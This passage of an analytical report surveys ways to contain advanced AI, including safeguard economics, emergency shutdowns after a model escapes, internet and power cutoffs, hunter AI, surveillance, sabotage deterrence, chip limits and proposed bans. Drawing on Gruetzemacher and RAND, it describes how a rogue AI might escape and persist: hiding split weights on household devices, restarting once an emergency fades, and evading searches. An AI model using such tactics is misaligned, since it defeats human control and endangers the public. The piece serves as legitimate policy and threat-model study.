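If all three are true, safeguards delay the failure and make it worse. A climber who is certain to fall is better off slipping near the ground than using equipment that holds until she is near the top.

Suppose a company plans five generations of AI. A failure in the first would do one unit of harm, and a failure in each later generation would do ten times as much as in the one before, up to 10,000 units in the fifth. The table gives the expected harm for safeguards of different quality. The middle column covers the case where the first failure frightens everyone into stopping, and the last column covers the case where development continues after every failure.

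| Chance of failure in each generation | Expected harm if the first failure ends development | Expected harm if development continues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 391 | 5,556 |
| 10% | 738 | 1,111 |
| 1% | 107 | 111 |

If the first failure ends development, cutting the safeguards' chance of failure from 50% to 10% nearly doubles the expected harm, because the company is much more likely to reach the fifth generation. Very good safeguards still reduce the harm. If development continues after a failure, better safeguards always reduce it.

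Anthropic's decisions give the third assumption some support. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and two months later better safeguards allowed it to release Claude Fable 5.

The first assumption is harder to defend. Over an unlimited number of generations, even a 1% chance of failure in each makes an eventual failure almost certain. But the chance need not stay the same, and a company can stop after five generations. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this kind of optimism faces serious difficulties, as does the reply that safeguards could limit the harm when a system fails. The reply about safeguards is strongest for simple barriers such as a spending cap, provided the company doesn't raise the cap because the agent has behaved well.

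The argument also depends on small failures stopping people from building something worse. The record from 2026 gives little reason to expect this. After the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents, companies improved their sandboxes and monitoring but continued to release stronger models. If this pattern holds, removing safeguards would mostly add failures without preventing later ones.

Anthropic's collective-action argument leads to a similar reply. If competitors will build more powerful systems whether or not Anthropic has good safeguards, those safeguards have less influence on how powerful AI becomes, which weakens the third assumption. The objection is stronger against a policy that a company would obey, such as version 1.0, under which training stopped without adequate containment and resumed once it was in place. Even then, a company could avoid the problem by setting a capability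 limit that it could not exceed just because it had good safeguards. No version of Anthropic's policy contains such a limit.

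## Containing AI beyond the developer's own computers

A company's safety framework covers only its own models, and mostly while they are on its own computers. It gives the company no way to recapture a model that has copied itself elsewhere or to stop another developer from building something more dangerous. Proposals for these two problems rely on powers that no company has, such as switching off a country's networks or inspecting every large data centre.

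### Cutting off an escaped system

Most incidents so far have been mild. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses "deviation" for an event that causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. The Hugging Face break-in was probably a deviation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers planning for catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly.

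Under the plan, authorities would cut off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that the system needs to run and spread. This doesn't depend on outwitting it. Gruetzemacher divides the measures into three classes.

| Class | If the system is resisting control | If automated systems are failing together by accident | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate particular machines, send in "countermeasure AI" | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Disruption to one data centre at most |
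| 1 | Split or shut down networks, deny the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks | Severe economic damage, possible collapse of supply chains |
| 2 | Shut down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries | Near-certain catastrophe, with billions losing food, water or medical care |

Automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt a stock market when prices fall too fast, are well suited to accidents. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install them now without losing much political support. A breaker should also fail safe by disconnecting the systems if somebody tampers with it. Responding to an adversary requires deliberate steps, each kept in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

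Authorities should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would do. They also have to allow for false alarms. A shutdown that costs $200 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20%. That chance may be hard to estimate. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, yet a less capable guard is most likely to fail at these jobs. Even a guard that can shut a system down may see no reason to do so if the system hides well.

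Speed also matters because, just after an escape, even a very capable system may still depend on a few computers that people can identify. Once it has spread to household devices, shutting down data centres may no longer be enough. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) therefore advises developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

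Stopping the system doesn't get rid of it. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the emergency seems to be ending, the program reassembles the weights and restarts the system. Clean-up therefore has to be almost perfect. If people clean 99.9% of a million infected devices, 1,000 copies remain, and if those double every day, there will be more than a million again in ten days. The surest remedy is to leave the networks off until people have replaced the hardware. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage is already close to existential.

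Preparation could make such choices less desperate. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from human-controlled equipment, and power stations with physical switches that no software can override. Enforcing these limits does not require a guard as intelligent as the system. Reserves of food and medicine would also help, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it.

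### Shutting down the internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Vermeer examines three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

The first option is to shut down the internet. One method is to attack the domain name system, which translates website names and other domain names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all 12 shut down their servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when the copies stored elsewhere expired. But a capable AI could store the numerical addresses in advance and use them directly.

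The largest network operators could also withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a rogue AI might set up other routes through machines it controls.

Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. However, there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

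The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection, so the attack could wreck the power grid that people depend on while sparing the AI's computers. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate.

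### Sending AI after AI

AI tools might do less damage to infrastructure. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves across the world's computers and use up the processing power a rogue AI needs. He also discusses a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue's copies and delete them. Both are speculative. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than a shutdown or a nuclear pulse, but they could also get out of control.

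An AI built to hunt a rogue AI would need to break into computers and adapt as its target fights back, while staying under human control. Vermeer warns that these requirements may be incompatible, since a hunter that must wait for permission could lose to a rogue that doesn't. Gruetzemacher likewise expects that an effective hunter would have to be about as unconstrained as its target. If so, the hunter would itself need containing, because it would be a second highly capable system spreading through other people's machines. The regress of guards, in which each guard needs another to watch it, would apply to the hunter too, and the hunter would have far more power than an ordinary monitor.

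Vermeer treats a kill switch as an optional safeguard for digital vermin because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without the switch, though, the owners also lose that way of shutting the vermin down.

Governments could give the hunter whole data centres, while a rogue has to steal computing power from scattered devices. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the constraints on the hunter's freedom. The owners of infected machines could also let the hunter in, as they do with antivirus software, so it wouldn't need to break in. If the developer still has the rogue's weights, an ordinary program could search for matching files. But the rogue could defeat that search by encrypting or retraining its copies, and it would keep the program off machines it already controls. Simple tools could therefore clean many of the machines, but the rest would be the hardest to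 clean and might still require a dangerous hunter.

Vermeer concludes that without dependable ways to recapture an escaped AI system, preventing escape is essential. But one company's prevention doesn't help if another company's system escapes.

### Containment that looks impossible

Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues that useful technologies have almost always spread. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, and fifty years later it had about 1,000. He considers nuclear weapons at best a partial exception, because thousands of warheads remain and there have been many close calls. In the passage from his book that Rowe (2025) reprints in *From the Page*, he defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage.

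Suleyman writes in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023) that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible" but that it "must be possible". The need for containment is a reason to look for a solution, but it is not evidence that one exists. He suggests judging how hard a technology will be to contain by asking, for example, whether it has many uses, is getting cheaper, can act autonomously and gives countries a strategic advantage. All four are true of AI, which makes it harder to contain. The main factor in favour of containment is that advanced chips depend on scarce materials, machines and expertise, though he expects this to help only in the near term.

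Suleyman wants the power to contain AI spread among many institutions, through licences for developers, audits, treaties and public pressure. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he compares this to the strict licensing that made aircraft safe. Auditors and regulators would check the companies, which would also hire their own critics. The comparison is limited because an airliner, unlike AI software, can't copy itself and is hard to hide if stolen.

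Suleyman also recognises that a government strong enough to prevent misuse everywhere could become oppressive. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes his warning that "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia." He wants a narrow path between complete openness and excessive control, but how much surveillance that path allows depends on how much harm one person could do with the technology.

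### Watching everyone

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what would follow if one person could do enormous harm. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physicists might have found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

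Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

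To show what prevention might take, Nick Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

The software would have to be extremely accurate, though not cleverer than the people it watches. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon, and one in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real attacker. Bostrom suspects that after the loss of several cities, the public might support locking up innocent people at that rate. The software could also miss attackers who were following an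 AI system's plan, if each step looked harmless by itself.

In Bostrom's scenario, both AI and people check the officers. But these checks don't constrain whoever controls them, and an oppressive government could use the same system to crush opposition. Surveillance within countries also doesn't stop a government from building the dangerous technology itself, so he adds strong global governance. He acknowledges that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He argues that the hypothesis counts in favour of both measures to the extent that it is likely to be true, but he doesn't conclude that the world should adopt either.

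### A guardian with a 200-year term

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes an AI system that would prevent dangerous technologies, including stronger AI, while people worked out how to build superintelligence safely. The system would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

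Goertzel argues that people can't halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that human institutions won't be able to keep watch. He also thinks an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stayed friendly while redesigning itself. When critics asked how the nanny could recognise a project to build something cleverer than itself, he compared the nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees.

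A nanny AI only partly avoids the need for a guard as capable as the system it contains. It can be weaker than the superintelligence it prevents, because it has to outwit the people building that system rather than the finished system. But it must still be superhuman and powerful enough to control the world.

Hardly anyone could check the AI Goertzel proposes, so he relies on its built-in goals. These include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, and doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it. The AI should also listen to people who think it has misunderstood its instructions. But it might misunderstand that instruction too, and the inhibition against changing its goals would then preserve the mistake. Goertzel admits that this problem has no perfect solution and argues that the alternatives may be worse.

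Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, that making an AI nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Their objection has become stronger since 2011. Goertzel had in mind a system with explicitly written goals, and conceded that the task might be harder for a design its makers understood poorly. Today's leading models are neural networks whose goals nobody can directly read or write. If developers could give one of them goals reliable enough for it to govern the world for 200 years, they would have solved much of the problem the nanny was supposed to give them time to solve.

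### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival countries might contain one another's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power can safely let another build superintelligence first, because the winner might dominate the others or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Threatened countries could therefore sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a strike on a data centre. The threat of sabotage would deter countries from trying, in a standoff the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

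A country can guard against a rival's AI with spies, hackers and perhaps missiles. It doesn't need a superintelligence, because a large data centre is much easier to damage than to build. But no higher authority checks the countries, so each would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing this danger by making data centres more transparent, placing them far from cities and agreeing in advance how responses would escalate.

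The threat works only if countries notice the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems doing AI research by themselves, which might compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a rival that took six months to detect the project would face five years of progress. Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents in projects that looked acceptable. A government might not openly seek dominance and still lose control of a system it believed to be safe.

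### Counting chips instead of outsmarting AI

Both the nanny and the Panopticon have to recognise dangerous activity among everything that people do. Enforcing limits on computing hardware requires much less understanding. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips, read the electricity meter and compare both with sales records without knowing how the model works or being able to predict what it would do. Countries could also inspect one another's sites, so that they don't all have to trust a single guard.

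Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw more than 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity company.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chips, partly through software that reports their location. One way to verify a location is to send the chip a signal that it must answer using a secret key stored inside it, and to time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the key is at most 150 kilometres away. A superintelligence can't get around that speed limit, but somebody might extract the key from the chip and leave it where the chip is supposed to be. The method also doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

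The greater difficulty is that training keeps getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. After three years at that rate, the run in the example would need about 134 chips, which could fit in an ordinary office building. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a cap at that level would already have missed them.

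To keep capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap about sixfold every year, and each reduction would bring more buildings under inspection. Inspections would begin with a few large data centres and gradually approach the surveillance that Bostrom describes. A cap might also slow improvements in algorithms, since researchers need computing power for experiments. Hardware limits could therefore delay a given level of capability, perhaps by several years, but they probably can't contain it permanently.

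Limits on training also do nothing about models that already exist. Anyone with a copy of the weights can skip the training and pay only to run the model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about 46 cents in three years. Chip limits therefore have to be combined with protection of the weights.

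### Bans and treaties

Current political proposals differ in how easy it would be to check compliance. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would stop construction of new US data centres until Congress passes laws on AI's dangers. Inspectors could enforce this easily, since a data centre is hard to build in secret. But existing data centres would keep running, and their owners would still benefit from better algorithms.

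In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a broader bill, which had not become law by early December. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the Hugging Face attack. It said the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

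*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The ban covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition addresses the danger more directly than a limit on chips, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. But regulators can count chips before training begins, whereas they may have to test a finished model to learn whether it is illegal. The testing claim would then apply, because the forbidden system would already exist. Regulators could reduce this problem by combining the ban with a hardware limit set well below the level at which they expect superintelligence.

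A national ban also leaves other countries free to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues call treaties without verification "toothless", because each side will suspect the other of secret work, and they doubt that armed forces would give up the capabilities a treaty would forbid. Inspecting data centres would do more to ease suspicions of secret work than to persuade armed forces to give up those capabilities. A binding, verified limit would also greatly weaken Anthropic's argument that a company pausing alone merely falls behind.

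The UK is seeking a looser agreement. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. These terms would not limit hardware or capability, so countries could sign and keep building stronger systems. Independent checks could still matter if inspectors get access to data centres as well as companies' reports, because a later treaty with firm limits would need experienced inspectors.
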